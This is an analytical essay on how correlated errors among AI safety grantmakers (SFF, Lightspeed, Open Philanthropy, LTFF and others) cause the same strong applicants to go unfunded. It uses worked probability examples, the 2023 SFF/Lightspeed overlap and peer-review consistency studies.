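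The same derivation applies to weak applicants. If each funder accepts an applicant with probability p, a second funder raises the chance of a grant by (1 − ρ)p(1 − p). A second funder therefore adds 24(1 − ρ) strong grants and 81(1 − ρ) weak ones. At ρ = 0.5, that is 12 strong grants and about 40 weak ones, and the ratio remains 3.375 weak grants per strong grant.

If ρ is the same for both groups, correlation therefore shrinks the gains and losses from a second funder by the same proportion. Before evaluation costs, a second funder that was worth having is still worth having, but it adds less. Evaluation costs rise relative to the gain because the second funder still has to read the 850 applications that the first one rejected, or about 71 for each additional strong grant, compared with 35 when errors are independent.

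Correlation also makes a hierarchy more like a single funder, so requiring two approvals is much less effective at stopping weak projects. At ρ = 0.5, two funders who must both approve would support 48 strong applicants and about 50 weak ones, compared with 36 and 9 if their errors were independent.

The trade-off changes when ρ differs between the groups. With ρₛ for strong applicants and ρ_w for weak ones, the number of weak grants the second funder adds for each strong one is

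3.375 × (1 − ρ_w)/(1 − ρₛ)

If ρₛ is 0.5 and ρ_w is 0, the ratio doubles to 6.75. In that case the funders miss many of the same strong applicants, but their mistakes about weak ones are uncorrelated. If the values are reversed, the ratio falls to about 1.7. As Fanshawe and colleagues explain, a rule that accepts either positive test works best when the tests are negatively correlated among true cases and positively correlated among the rest. A good second funder therefore finds strong applicants that the first one misses, and wrongly approves only weak applicants that the first has already funded.

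For simplicity, the example assumes that the funders' decisions are equally correlated among strong and weak applicants, but ordinary scoring errors wouldn't quite produce this. Suppose the normally distributed noise in two funders' scores has a correlation of 0.5 for all applicants. With the example's acceptance rates, the correlation between their yes-or-no decisions would be about 0.33 among strong applicants and 0.25 among weak ones. The second funder would add about 16 strong grants and 61 weak ones, or 3.8 weak grants for each strong one, which is slightly worse than with independent errors. The correlation between scores also overstates the correlation between the resulting decisions.

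Correlation can also differ between groups of strong applicants. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) shows that inequality between groups can increase when evaluators' rankings are more correlated for one group than for another. For example, suppose two funders each reject 40% of strong applicants with a publication record and 40% of strong newcomers. If ρ is 0 for the published researchers and 0.5 for the newcomers, 16% of the published researchers and 28% of the newcomers get no grant. Neither funder would see this gap in its own rejection rates, which are 40% for both groups.

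### Noise, strict standards and bargaining power

A strong applicant can go unfunded for reasons that have little to do with correlation, such as random noise from a reviewer being tired or rushed. Noise raises q, but if the noise at two funders is unrelated, a rejection by one doesn't change a strong applicant's chance of rejection by the other. Even reapplying to the same funder would give the applicant a new chance.

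Engineers contrast random failures with systematic ones. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault. Similarly, a funder that misunderstands a whole type of research may reject it every round. Its errors are systematic, but they are correlated with another funder's only if that funder misunderstands the same research.

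High bars and correlated errors can lead funders to miss similar numbers of strong applicants. If two funders with independent errors raise their bars until each accepts only 5% of weak applicants, together they miss about 30 of the 100 strong ones. Two funders with the original bar and an error correlation of 0.5 miss 28. The strict funders could find more strong applicants by lowering their bars, while the correlated funders have more to gain from an evaluator who thinks differently.

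A dominant funder also has bargaining power. It can hold down salaries, impose reporting requirements or steer a grantee towards its preferred topics, because the grantee has no other source of funding. It could do this even if it judged every applicant perfectly. Correlated errors can strengthen the position of successful applicants, though those who receive no offer are worse off. If both funders considered everyone, 36% of strong applicants would receive two offers with independent errors, 48% at ρ = 0.5 and 60% at ρ = 1. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that when employers share a hiring algorithm, the people it favours get several offers and may be able to negotiate higher wages.

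### If the number of grants is fixed

The calculations so far assume each funder keeps the same bar, so a higher correlation means fewer grants. Hedden and Raghavan object that arguments against shared algorithms often depend on this assumption. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers rank candidates alike. An employer whose first choice has taken another job hires the next person on its list, so rejection by one employer doesn't imply rejection by the next.

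The objection substantially reduces the loss in the example. Two funders with independent errors make 255 grants in total, 84 of them to strong applicants. If two funders with identical scores also committed to making 255 grants, they would continue down their shared list and fund about 76 strong applicants and 179 weak ones. Perfect correlation would then mean 8 fewer grants to strong applicants, compared with 24 fewer when the bar is fixed.

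The fixed-bar calculation fits better when funders who run out of applicants above their bar save the remaining money, while the calculation with a fixed number of grants fits better when they must spend their budget.

Even when the number of places is fixed, independent judgments can improve the choice of people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two employers who each hire one candidate. It shows that they can make worse hires overall when they share a ranking than when each uses its own, even if the shared ranking is more accurate. The paper illustrates why with a committee that has chosen one person and needs another. The committee can take the next name on its list or rank everyone afresh. Under plausible conditions the new ranking is better, because it gives the committee a chance to correct a mistake in the old one.

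Hedden and Raghavan found the same advantage in simulations with 1,000 candidates, where employers with independent scores chose better people than employers who shared one equally accurate score. Employers who all used the average of the independent scores did slightly better still, as did the funder that averaged two readers' scores in the earlier example. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that employers have a reason to look for good candidates others overlook. Funders who care about results have a similar reason, since a grant makes more difference to someone nobody else would support. But a funder may wait years to learn whether an unusual grant was a good one, while an employer can usually judge an unusual hire within months.

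### A shared blind spot

Funders' errors can be correlated even if the funders have no contact with each other. Engineers found the same effect when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write programs for the same task, hoping the programs would fail on different inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) provided a theory of these coincident errors. Its central idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, is that some inputs are harder than others, so programs written separately tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

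The argument carries over to applicants. Let q(x) be the probability that a funder of a given type rejects strong applicant x, and let q be the average of q(x) over all strong applicants. If two such funders judge each applicant independently, both reject a randomly chosen strong applicant with probability

average of q(x)² = q² + variance of q(x)

Funders' errors become more correlated as strong applicants differ more in how easy they are to recognise. Some of this variation may reflect true quality, because an outstanding applicant is easier to recognise than a fairly good one, which is why the definition requires applicants of equal quality. The rest depends on what the funders are able to recognise.

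The extreme case is a shared blind spot, a set of strong applicants whom no evaluator with a given worldview can recognise as strong. A worldview here means a funder's beliefs about how AI risk arises and which kinds of work reduce it. Suppose that funders with one worldview cannot recognise 25 of the 100 strong applicants, and that each funder has an independent 80% chance of recognising each of the other 75. A single funder then misses 25 + 15 = 40 strong applicants, as in the original example. Two such funders both miss 25 + 3 = 28, which corresponds to ρ = 0.5.

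Adding like-minded funders barely helps. Five of them still miss 25 strong applicants, while five funders with independent errors would miss about 1. The next table compares these cases with a milder form of dependence, in which there is a common opinion of each strong applicant, unfavourable for 40% of them. Each funder adopts it with 71% probability and otherwise decides independently, which also gives every pair of funders a correlation of 0.5.

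| Number of funders | Missed, independent errors | Missed, common opinion | Missed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 16 | 28 | 28 |
| 3 | 6 | 22 | 26 |
| 5 | 1 | 15 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 25 |

A correlation measured between pairs of funders therefore can't show how many strong applicants a larger group would miss. Ten funders who share a common opinion miss only 6, because as funders are added, one eventually disagrees. Funders who share a blind spot all miss the same 25 people, however many funders there are.

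Real blind spots are probably only partial. A funder might occasionally support work it doesn't understand because a trusted colleague recommends it. Such exceptions help slowly. If each like-minded funder accepted 5% of the 25 hidden applicants, five funders would still miss about 19 of them, and ten would miss about 15.

Adding a funder with a different worldview helps much more than adding a like-minded one. Suppose the new funder is equally skilled but has its own blind spot, which covers 25 strong applicants outside the first funder's blind spot. It recognises each of the other strong applicants with a probability of 80%. Together, it and one funder of the original type leave only 12 strong applicants unfunded, which is fewer than a group of five like-minded funders would miss. Two independent funders would miss 16. The pair with different worldviews does better because each funder is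 good at recognising the applicants in the other's blind spot, so their errors are negatively correlated, at about −0.17.

If there are already five like-minded funders, adding this one reduces the number of missed applicants from 25 to 5, while a sixth like-minded funder would find almost none of them. The new funder would be useful even if it recognised only one in five of the 25, because it would fund 5 people whom the others would never support.

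If a second funder with a different worldview made mistakes about weak applicants independently of a single existing funder, it would also add 81 weak grants along with 28 strong ones, or 2.9 weak grants for each strong one. A like-minded second funder whose mistakes about weak applicants were equally independent would add the same 81 weak grants but only 12 strong ones. The different worldview has no advantage if it is wrong about what reduces AI risk, because the projects that funder prefers would then be weak and existing funders would have been right to reject them.

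### Why concentration makes outcomes more extreme

Concentrating decisions also raises the risk that no strong applicant gets a grant, even when nobody could have had a second chance. Suppose each applicant goes to only one funder. A funder's worldview has a 75% chance of suiting the strong applicants of its time, in which case the funder accepts 80% of them. Otherwise it accepts none. If one funder handles all 100 strong applicants, it supports 60 on average but has a 25% chance of supporting nobody. If two funders with independent worldviews handle 50 applicants each, the average is still 60, but the chance that nobody gets a grant falls to about 6%. The chance of the best outcome, 80 grants, also falls, from 75% to about 56%.

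Sah makes the same argument about political authority by comparing it to investing. The expected return is the same whether one randomly chosen manager invests all of a society's wealth or several managers each invest an equal share. But the return varies more with one manager, because nobody else's good decisions can offset that person's bad ones.

*The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1991) extends this to managers who choose their successors. Good managers are more likely than bad ones to appoint good successors. Suppose, with invented figures, that good managers do so 80% of the time and bad managers 40%. In the long run, two-thirds of managers are good, whether two managers each appoint their own successor or one boss fills both positions.

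| | Both good | One good, one bad | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each manager appoints one successor | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| One boss appoints both | 48% | 37% | 15% |

Centralised selection makes outcomes more likely to be all good or all bad. When one boss appoints two people, the quality of the appointees is correlated because both choices depend on that boss's judgment. Grantmakers make similar choices when they select regrantors, evaluators or the founders of organisations that will later hire and fund others.

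Correlation between funders weakens the protection that comes from having several of them. Let σ² be the variance in results if one funder made all the decisions, let N be the effective number of funders, and let r be the correlation between the funders' overall results. If they are otherwise alike, the variance for the field is

σ²[r + (1 − r)/N]

The funding expected for 2026 gives an N of about 3.0. If the funders' results were independent, the variance would be a third of a single funder's. If r were 0.5, it would be two-thirds, and adding more funders with the same correlation could not bring it below half.

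Sah and Stiglitz show that the effect of greater variance on expected output depends on how much each additional good manager contributes. Centralisation lowers expected output if each contributes less than the one before, and raises it if each contributes more. In research, several good groups working on the same problem may bring diminishing returns, which would favour decentralisation. A safety plan that works only if every part is good would favour centralisation, at least for someone indifferent to risk. Aversion to very bad outcomes moves the balance back towards decentralisation.

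A bad period can also have lasting effects. Sah describes economies that take many years to recover once their resources fall below some threshold. A research field could be similarly slow to recover if its experienced people left during a few years of poor funding decisions.

The average may also change. A field with fewer decision-makers can choose each one more carefully and may get better people. Sah accepts that selecting on merit is better than selecting through connections, but doubts that it can make up for concentration. Nobody can fully foresee which abilities will matter later, and selection procedures adapt slowly. A larger group of decision-makers is likely to cover a wider range of abilities from the start.

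## Why funders might miss the same people

Alignment funders could make correlated errors for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. If two funders rely on the same referee, one of them can ask someone else. If both rely on a donor who won't pay for a certain kind of work, applicants who do that work need another source of money, however well the funders judge them.

### A shared view of which work matters

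Grantmakers can't study every proposal closely, so they use their worldview to decide which ones deserve the time. If two funders believe that a type of work does nothing to reduce AI risk, both will reject everyone who does it, including the few whose work would have helped. Averaging opinions within each funder reduces the effect of individual errors, but not of a belief that everyone there shares. At the LTFF, for example, managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold.

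Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives an example from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its own work on the subject. If Hendrycks is right, several funders made the same false positives. That doesn't identify any strong applicant they rejected, although money spent on a fashionable topic isn't available for others. (Transformer is an online publication about AI, and Coefficient is its main funder.)

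Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, wrote in late 2024 that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe at all. He added that its grantees often advocated different policies, sometimes nearly opposite ones. Funders may find it harder to accommodate disagreement about how to do the work, because they can welcome an unfamiliar conclusion while still expecting a familiar kind of argument for it.

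### Recruitment from one community

People learn what good work looks like from the jobs they have had. If funders all hire former researchers, their staff may find a lobbying plan harder to assess than a research proposal.

Jason Green-Lowe claimed in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series of posts, that academic-style thinkers outnumber political advocates by about four to one on AI safety grantmaking teams. He had a stake in the question, because he had run the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed after the main funders declined to support it.

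Green-Lowe counted staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF, using LinkedIn profiles and official biographies. He counted someone as a full advocate only if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including a role persuading others to adopt a political position. Research on AI governance did not qualify. He gave partial weight to people with less experience.

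| Background | People | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political experience | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| About a year of political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | | 5 | 19 |

The ratio of 3.8 researchers to one advocate depends heavily on the five close calls, which appear to include jobs at Longview that were still vacant. It would be 2.2 to one if all five counted as advocates and 8.6 to one if they all counted as researchers. Green-Lowe also put some recent graduates in the research group and left out SFF's anonymous recommenders. Still, researchers outnumber advocates under any of these choices.

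It is harder to show that this staffing caused the funding decisions. Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. If funders had hired 24 people from that field at random, they would have about 18 researchers and 6 advocates, close to the 19 and 5 he counted. Researchers may be common among grantmakers because they are common in the field, and they may be common in the field because grantmakers funded them. These effects could reinforce each other, and a count taken at one time can't separate them.

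Green-Lowe sent drafts to all five funders. Several corrected factual errors, but he said none answered his main objection. One grant manager replied that public complaints of this kind make it harder to recruit people with political experience. Green-Lowe acknowledged that funders consult outside political experts, but thought many were junior and that staff could easily ignore them. He also credited Open Philanthropy for hiring a governance expert in April 2025 and Longview for advertising a policy post that June.

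A research background doesn't determine a grantmaker's opinions either. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser later called lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He said he was more agnostic about the danger than people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, but he wanted them to argue their case loudly. Green-Lowe also narrowed his claim in response to critics. He accepted that the field should propose five to ten times as many policy ideas as it turns into draft legislation, but objected to spending five to ten times as much effort on proposing as on drafting.

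### Policy applicants before and after 2022

In 2022, a policy worker whose own project the LTFF had funded in 2019 made a similar complaint, writing that the fund invited policy applications but almost never approved them. The worker cited one published policy grant, another that the fund had not yet written up, and five rejected applicants who all seemed competent. The five were someone at an established think tank, three groups planning new think tanks, and a group planning a mass campaign. Some applicants had heard that their projects carried serious risks that the fund couldn't specify, or that an anonymous adviser had vetoed the projects.

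Asya Bergal, who then headed the LTFF, replied that it regularly funded policy research but did apply a much higher bar to projects that would deal directly with policymakers. It had funded about three of those in the previous year, two of them new. She said the bar was higher because such projects could promote harmful policies, make an issue partisan, give policymakers a bad impression of everyone concerned about the long-term future, or discourage better groups from entering the area. She also doubted that the field had many good requests to make of policymakers about AI.

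Her reply confirms that the fund treated one class of applicants differently, but doesn't show that it misjudged them. Oliver Habryka, a manager at the fund, said he was probably its member most sceptical of policy work. He said he asked alignment researchers similar questions, and knew of almost no policy successes concerning the long-term future. The applicant answered that the fund's own 2019 grant had led to better risk management policy in the UK. Published grants are also an incomplete record. According to Habryka, nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to write about their grants, so it often referred the good ones to private donors.

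At least one of the five rejected groups got money from FTX, the cryptocurrency company whose founder was then a major donor. That source disappeared when FTX collapsed later in 2022, and the LTFF itself closed in 2026. Meanwhile, Green-Lowe estimates that Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance grew to more than $100 million a year. Funders don't reject policy work as a class today. The dispute is now about how to balance research and advocacy, and whether anyone will fund lobbying.

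### The same referees and advisers

Grantmakers often ask people who know an applicant what they think of her. *What's wrong with grantmaking* counts how strongly former colleagues endorse an applicant as part of its assessment. In a small field, two funders may well call the same former colleague.

Suppose each funder follows the same referee's opinion on half of its applications and decides independently on the rest. Both follow the referee on a quarter of applications, so the error correlation is 0.25. With the acceptance rates in the earlier example, the second funder would accept 45% of the strong applicants the first rejected, compared with 60% if the funders shared no referee. Moderate reliance on a shared referee therefore does limited harm on average. It does more harm to an applicant whose only well-known referee dislikes her work, and a newcomer may have no referee either funder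 trusts.

The Center for AI Policy's rejections show how much advisers can matter. One SFF recommender told the group that he or she was "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Macroscopic's president wrote that it had consulted its grantmaking advisers before deciding. Neither message named the advisers, so the two funders may or may not have relied on the same people. Bergal said that she also relied heavily on people in policy for borderline cases, and that they disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good. Sharing advisers does more harm when experts often disagree than when they mostly agree, because two funders with different advisers would often have reached different decisions.

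Giving an adviser a veto causes another problem, because it creates a hierarchy in which a project needs the adviser's approval as well as the funder's. Habryka said the LTFF rarely asked more than one or two experts, but usually rejected biosecurity and policy projects if the expert's opinion was negative.

Close networks also save time. Alex Altair, who was choosing members of a small research team, told Transformer that accepting someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. A funder with one full-time grantmaker has the same reason to prefer familiar names. But if every funder saves time this way, the same unfamiliar people lose out each time. Open Philanthropy warned of this risk in 2016, saying its approach could leave many decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views".

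### Deference to other funders

A funder that hears about an earlier rejection may treat it as evidence against the applicant. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if firms label the projects they reject, other firms may judge labelled projects by a different rule than new ones.

Some deference makes sense. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a funder rejects 90% of weak applicants and 40% of strong ones, so a rejection makes the odds that someone is weak 2.25 times higher. Suppose the original cut-off was the best one for the full pool. With normally distributed noise, a second funder that knows about the rejection should raise its cut-off by

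ln(2.25)/1.53 = 0.53 standard deviations

where 1.53 is the distance between the average scores of strong and weak applicants. It would then accept 39% of the strong applicants whom the first had rejected, instead of 60%. It would also accept only 3.5% of the weak ones, instead of 10%. The second funder would add about 16 strong grants and 28 weak ones, compared with 24 and 81 if it knew nothing about the rejection.

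The adjustment is too large if the first funder often rejects people for reasons unrelated to quality. Muehlhauser wrote that most guesses he had seen about why Open Philanthropy declined a project were wrong. It often declined good projects because another organisation was better placed to fund them or because it had other priorities that quarter. If the first funder rejected half of all applicants for such reasons and judged the rest as before, the second should raise its cut-off by only 0.20. It would then accept 52% of the strong applicants instead of 39%. An applicant who can say why she was rejected may therefore have a better chance elsewhere, but many funders send only a form letter.

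Rejections can also accumulate. A third funder should give the second rejection less weight than the first, because the second funder had already become stricter after hearing about the first rejection. If it does, it accepts 28% of the strong applicants it sees, compared with 21% if it weighs both rejections equally. In this example, a strong applicant's chances fall at each step even though all three funders read the proposal independently.

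A small funder may pass over a strong group because it assumes that Coefficient will pay, which can leave the group without a grant just as a rejection would. Asking whether another funder would make the grant anyway is a sensible way to avoid wasting money, but only if somebody checks that the other funder does. Suppose the second funder in the example would have accepted 24 of the strong applicants the first rejected, but mistakenly leaves 10 of them to the first. Together they would fund 74 strong applicants instead of 84, although neither had underestimated those 10.

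### A common donor's restrictions

Grantmakers sometimes recommend a project that their donor won't fund. According to Muehlhauser, Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, had told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser's team considered such work urgent and neglected, and recommended it to other donors. If Good Ventures declined a strong project, the applicant lost a grant because of the donor's preference, not because the staff had misjudged her.

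A second evaluator funded by the same donor wouldn't help an applicant whom that donor's restrictions exclude. Because Moskovitz now gives through SFF as well as Coefficient, any restriction he applied to both would affect two apparently separate funders. Muehlhauser responded to concerns about dependence on one donor by saying that Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists and had moved tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year. Individually, they declined most of its recommendations, but together they often funded the recommended group. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, though Muehlhauser disputed this figure, particularly for his own team.

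Funders may restrict grants for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. A commenter in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* had no objection to Good Ventures refusing right-wing projects if it thought their ideas were bad, but did object if it was trying to avoid looking bad to influential Democrats, which the commenter thought might be the real reason. A donor who thinks the ideas are bad could be mistaken, and evidence might change the decision, whereas a donor worried about reputation could refuse a project even after agreeing that it is excellent. Donors with different political connections wouldn't face the same reputational risk, so this kind of gap should be easier for someone else to fill.

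Tax law restricts many donors at once. In the United States, 501(c)(4) groups can lobby far more than ordinary charities, but gifts to them bring donors fewer tax benefits. Open Philanthropy gave this as one reason for its "especially high bar" when it rejected the Center for AI Policy. A contributor to *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that legal status is a useful guide for individual donors because it shows who else can fund a group.

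A donor's preferences can distort how funders judge a project's merit. Habryka suspected that Open Philanthropy's estimates were least accurate on topics where Good Ventures worried about its reputation, because staff needed to keep agreeing with their main donor. Other funders can misjudge a project too, if they know only that Coefficient didn't fund it and conclude that it was weak.

### Similar AI models

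If two funders use similar AI models to summarise or rank applications, the same strong proposal may look weak to both. In its general guidance for grantmakers, NationSwell, a network of social-impact organisations, recommends keeping people in charge and adapting AI tools to each evaluation. In alignment funding, this cause of shared errors is still mainly hypothetical, but funders could easily introduce it without noticing.

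Having staff make the final decisions gives less protection against shared errors if they see only the applications that a model has kept. Suppose that two funders let the same model discard applications and that it wrongly removes 20 of the 100 strong ones. Staff at each funder then independently accept 75% of the remaining 80. Each funder accepts 60 strong applicants, as in the original example, but together they miss 25 instead of 16. The second funder accepts only 38% of the strong applicants whom the first missed. The funders could avoid this by having staff read a random sample of the discarded applications, or by using the model only to decide which applications to read first.

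### Proposals nobody writes

Researchers and founders learn what gets funded and plan accordingly. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, inventors who care mainly about acceptance develop the kinds of projects that evaluators like.

Suppose a researcher has time to write one proposal. A funder would have a 60% chance of accepting a conventional one and a 10% chance of accepting an unusual one. She will probably write the conventional one, even if she thinks the other is better. A second funder with the same tastes and independent errors would raise the chances of getting funded to 84% and 19%, so the gap would grow from 50 percentage points to 65. A second funder with the opposite tastes would give either proposal a 64% chance, and she could write whichever she preferred. Adding funders can therefore make proposals more alike if the new funders share the first one's tastes.

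In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about this in their own field, asking who wouldn't want to work on mechanistic interpretability when "Funders need grant recipients" and "There is free pizza." According to the 2022 complaint about the LTFF, talented policy people weren't starting projects because they believed nobody would fund them, a belief that could do harm even if it was wrong.

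Muehlhauser said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre policy work, but that years of searching had turned up few groups worth funding. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do this work because of its own and Good Ventures' earlier choices. Both could be right about what they had seen. If founders don't apply because they expect to be rejected, the grantmaker sees unspent money and no strong applicants being turned away.

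Clearer criteria would help applicants but might make them more alike. Green-Lowe wants funders to publish scoring rubrics, and says he might have refocused his group or declined to run it if he had known in 2023 what donors expected. One grantmaker told him that groups would chase the scores, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe thought a well-designed rubric could prevent most of that. But even an honest applicant would have reason to drop an idea that scored badly, and if all funders used the same rubric, she couldn't take the idea to one with different criteria.

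### When agreement reflects knowledge

Funders may agree because they know the field well and are right. They have seen many plans fail, they hear about problems that applicants leave out, and they know which projects duplicate existing work. An outsider without that knowledge might approve a project that several experienced grantmakers had good reason to reject. Bergal argued that people already working in policy, where a badly run project can damage other people's work, had a legitimate stake in the decision.

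A shared worldview can be worth having even if it leads funders to miss some strong applicants. Suppose it makes every funder miss the same 10 of the 100 strong applicants in the example, but also lowers the share of weak applicants each funder accepts from 10% to 5%. Each funder still accepts 60% of the other 90 strong applicants, and errors are otherwise independent.

| Funders | Strong funded without it | Strong funded with it | Weak funded without it | Weak funded with it |
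|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 54 | 90 | 45 |
| 2 | 84 | 76 | 171 | 88 |
| 5 | 99 | 89 | 369 | 204 |

With one funder, using the worldview as a filter is worthwhile if a strong grant gains less than 7.5 times what a weak one loses. The threshold rises to about 10 with two funders and about 17 with five. A good shared filter is more valuable when there are more funders, because each additional funder gives weak projects another chance to get through. This advantage disappears if the projects the filter removes are not weak.

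All five funders in Green-Lowe's count turned down the Center for AI Policy, and their explanations differed. Open Philanthropy doubted the group's political skills and lobbying record while praising other advocacy groups. Longview said it had found more promising policy projects than its donors could fund. One LTFF manager worried that the group blurred catastrophic risks with ordinary AI failures. Another was sceptical of political advocacy in general, the only one of these reasons that applied to the whole class of work.

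How much five rejections reveal about an applicant depends on how independent the funders are. With the example's acceptance rates and independent errors, five rejections would multiply the odds that an applicant is weak by 58. If the funders instead had the earlier shared blind spot, which hid 25 of 100 strong applicants, five rejections would multiply those odds by only 2.4, hardly more than the 2.25 from a single rejection. The defenders of agreement can therefore rely on the number of rejections only if the funders could have disagreed.

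Some tests could show whether funders agree because they share knowledge or because they share errors. A funder could hide references and earlier rejections from a random half of its readers and see whether their decisions differ from the other half's. It could ask experienced advocates and researchers to score the same proposals before they talk to each other. It could also record predictions about the projects it rejects, as Longview already does with numerical predictions for the grants it recommends. If grantmakers know a field well, their predictions should be accurate for projects that other funders later support, such as the policy group that went to FTX. They should also be as accurate for advocacy as for research. Advocacy results are slow and hard to measure, but Green-Lowe suggests measures such as the number of edits to bills and endorsements in congressional press releases.

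A more direct test would be to fund a random sample of the people whom every funder had rejected. If the five funders' errors were independent, only about 0.2% of those people would be strong, compared with about 4.5% if the funders shared the blind spot. A sample of 50 would have a 9% chance of including at least one strong applicant if the errors were independent, and a 90% chance with the blind spot. At $50,000 each, the grants would cost $2.5 million, and about 48 of the 50 recipients would be weak even if the blind spot existed. Someone from outside the five funders would also have to judge the results, since people with the same blind spot might not recognise a success.

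## How often separate evaluators reject the same applicants

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of several alignment funders' decisions on the same applicants. The Center for AI Policy was rejected five times, but that is only one applicant. The closest thing to direct evidence is a list of grants from 2023, and the better measurements come from other fields.

### Two grant rounds in 2023

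In the second half of 2023, SFF and Lightspeed Grants ran funding rounds at the same time, with similar pools of applicants but different recommenders. They asked their evaluators for similar judgments. Each Lightspeed evaluator estimated how much value a project would create at various funding levels, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*. The announcement by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists the grants from both rounds together. The table below counts a recipient under SFF only if SFF's main round recommended money for it.

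| Recommended by | Recipients | Lightspeed's money | SFF's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed only | 84 | $7.4m | none |
| SFF only | 23 | none | $4.0m |
| Both | 11 | $2.2m | $5.1m |

Eleven recipients appear on both lists, making up about a third of SFF's and an eighth of Lightspeed's. They received 56% of the money SFF recommended, so the overlap looks larger when measured in dollars.

Neither program published how many people applied to both, so it is unclear whether eleven shared recipients is more than chance would produce. Lightspeed received about 600 requests. If the same 600 applicants had applied to SFF, and each program had chosen its recipients at random, about 5 would have received money from both. The number would be about 16 with a shared pool of 200, and eleven with a shared pool of about 290.

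The applicant pools can't have been identical, because SFF mainly funds organisations. The announcement doesn't yet list a receiving organisation for 68 of Lightspeed's 95 recipients, and many of these appear to be one-person projects. All eleven recipients that both funders supported are among the 27 with a listed organisation.

The two sets of decisions weren't independent either. Jaan Tallinn was the largest funder in both rounds. Lightspeed set its amounts first, and SFF took them into account to avoid overfunding any applicant. An SFF recommender might have admired a project and still recommended nothing because Lightspeed had already funded it. Orthogonal, an alignment research group, got $493,000 from Lightspeed's evaluators and $0 from SFF's. SFF's evaluators may have disagreed about its merits, or they may have thought it already had enough money.

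The amounts are equally hard to interpret because one program was partly filling gaps left by the other. Lightspeed recommended about $16,000 for the Center for AI Safety, and SFF recommended $893,000. For the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, Lightspeed recommended $231,500 and SFF recommended $12,000. If the two funders had decided independently, differences this large would clearly show that they disagreed about how much each group could usefully spend.

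The announcement also leaves out the applicants both programs rejected, who matter most for studying correlated errors. An anonymous list of both programs' decisions would show how often they agreed, though not how often both were wrong.

### Panels that read the same proposals

Researchers who study peer review have made cleaner comparisons by giving the same papers or proposals to two panels. In 2014, the machine learning conference NeurIPS tested its reviewing this way by giving 166 papers to two separate committees. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. If each had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

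Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) analysed a larger version of the experiment, covering a tenth of the submissions to the 2021 conference. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers. About half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its reviews.

Grant panels disagree about as often. In 1977, the US National Science Foundation had a second panel review 150 proposals, and the decisions differed for 24–30% of them. The closest parallel to applying to a second funder is a Canadian comparison of 248 proposals that researchers had sent to two agencies with similar review processes. The agencies disagreed on 27%. In an Australian test with 60 applications from early-career researchers, two panels disagreed on 17%.

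These results are encouraging for someone who was recently rejected. The 2014 NeurIPS counts fit the assumptions that a quarter of the papers were strong, that each committee accepted 70% of those and 12% of the rest, and that the committees' errors were independent. In that case, a strong paper that one committee rejected would still have a 70% chance of being accepted by the other. But other assumptions fit the counts equally well, including some with correlated errors.

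*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) came closer to holding quality fixed. In the study, 43 reviewers assessed 25 cancer research applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and showed no agreement about which were better. NIH eventually funded all 25, some after revision, so they probably varied less in quality than an ordinary pool. If the reviewers had shared many errors, their scores should have agreed even within this narrow range.

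But the sample was missing the applications that matter most here, strong proposals of a kind that an entire field of reviewers could not recognise as strong. NIH would probably never have funded them, so Pier and colleagues couldn't have included them.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, counted later citations of the 2014 NeurIPS submissions. Reviewers' scores didn't predict citations among accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. The committees seem to have been better at identifying poor papers than at picking out the best ones. Citations are an imperfect check, though, since they come largely from the same field as the reviewers.

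### Job applicants whom every employer rejects

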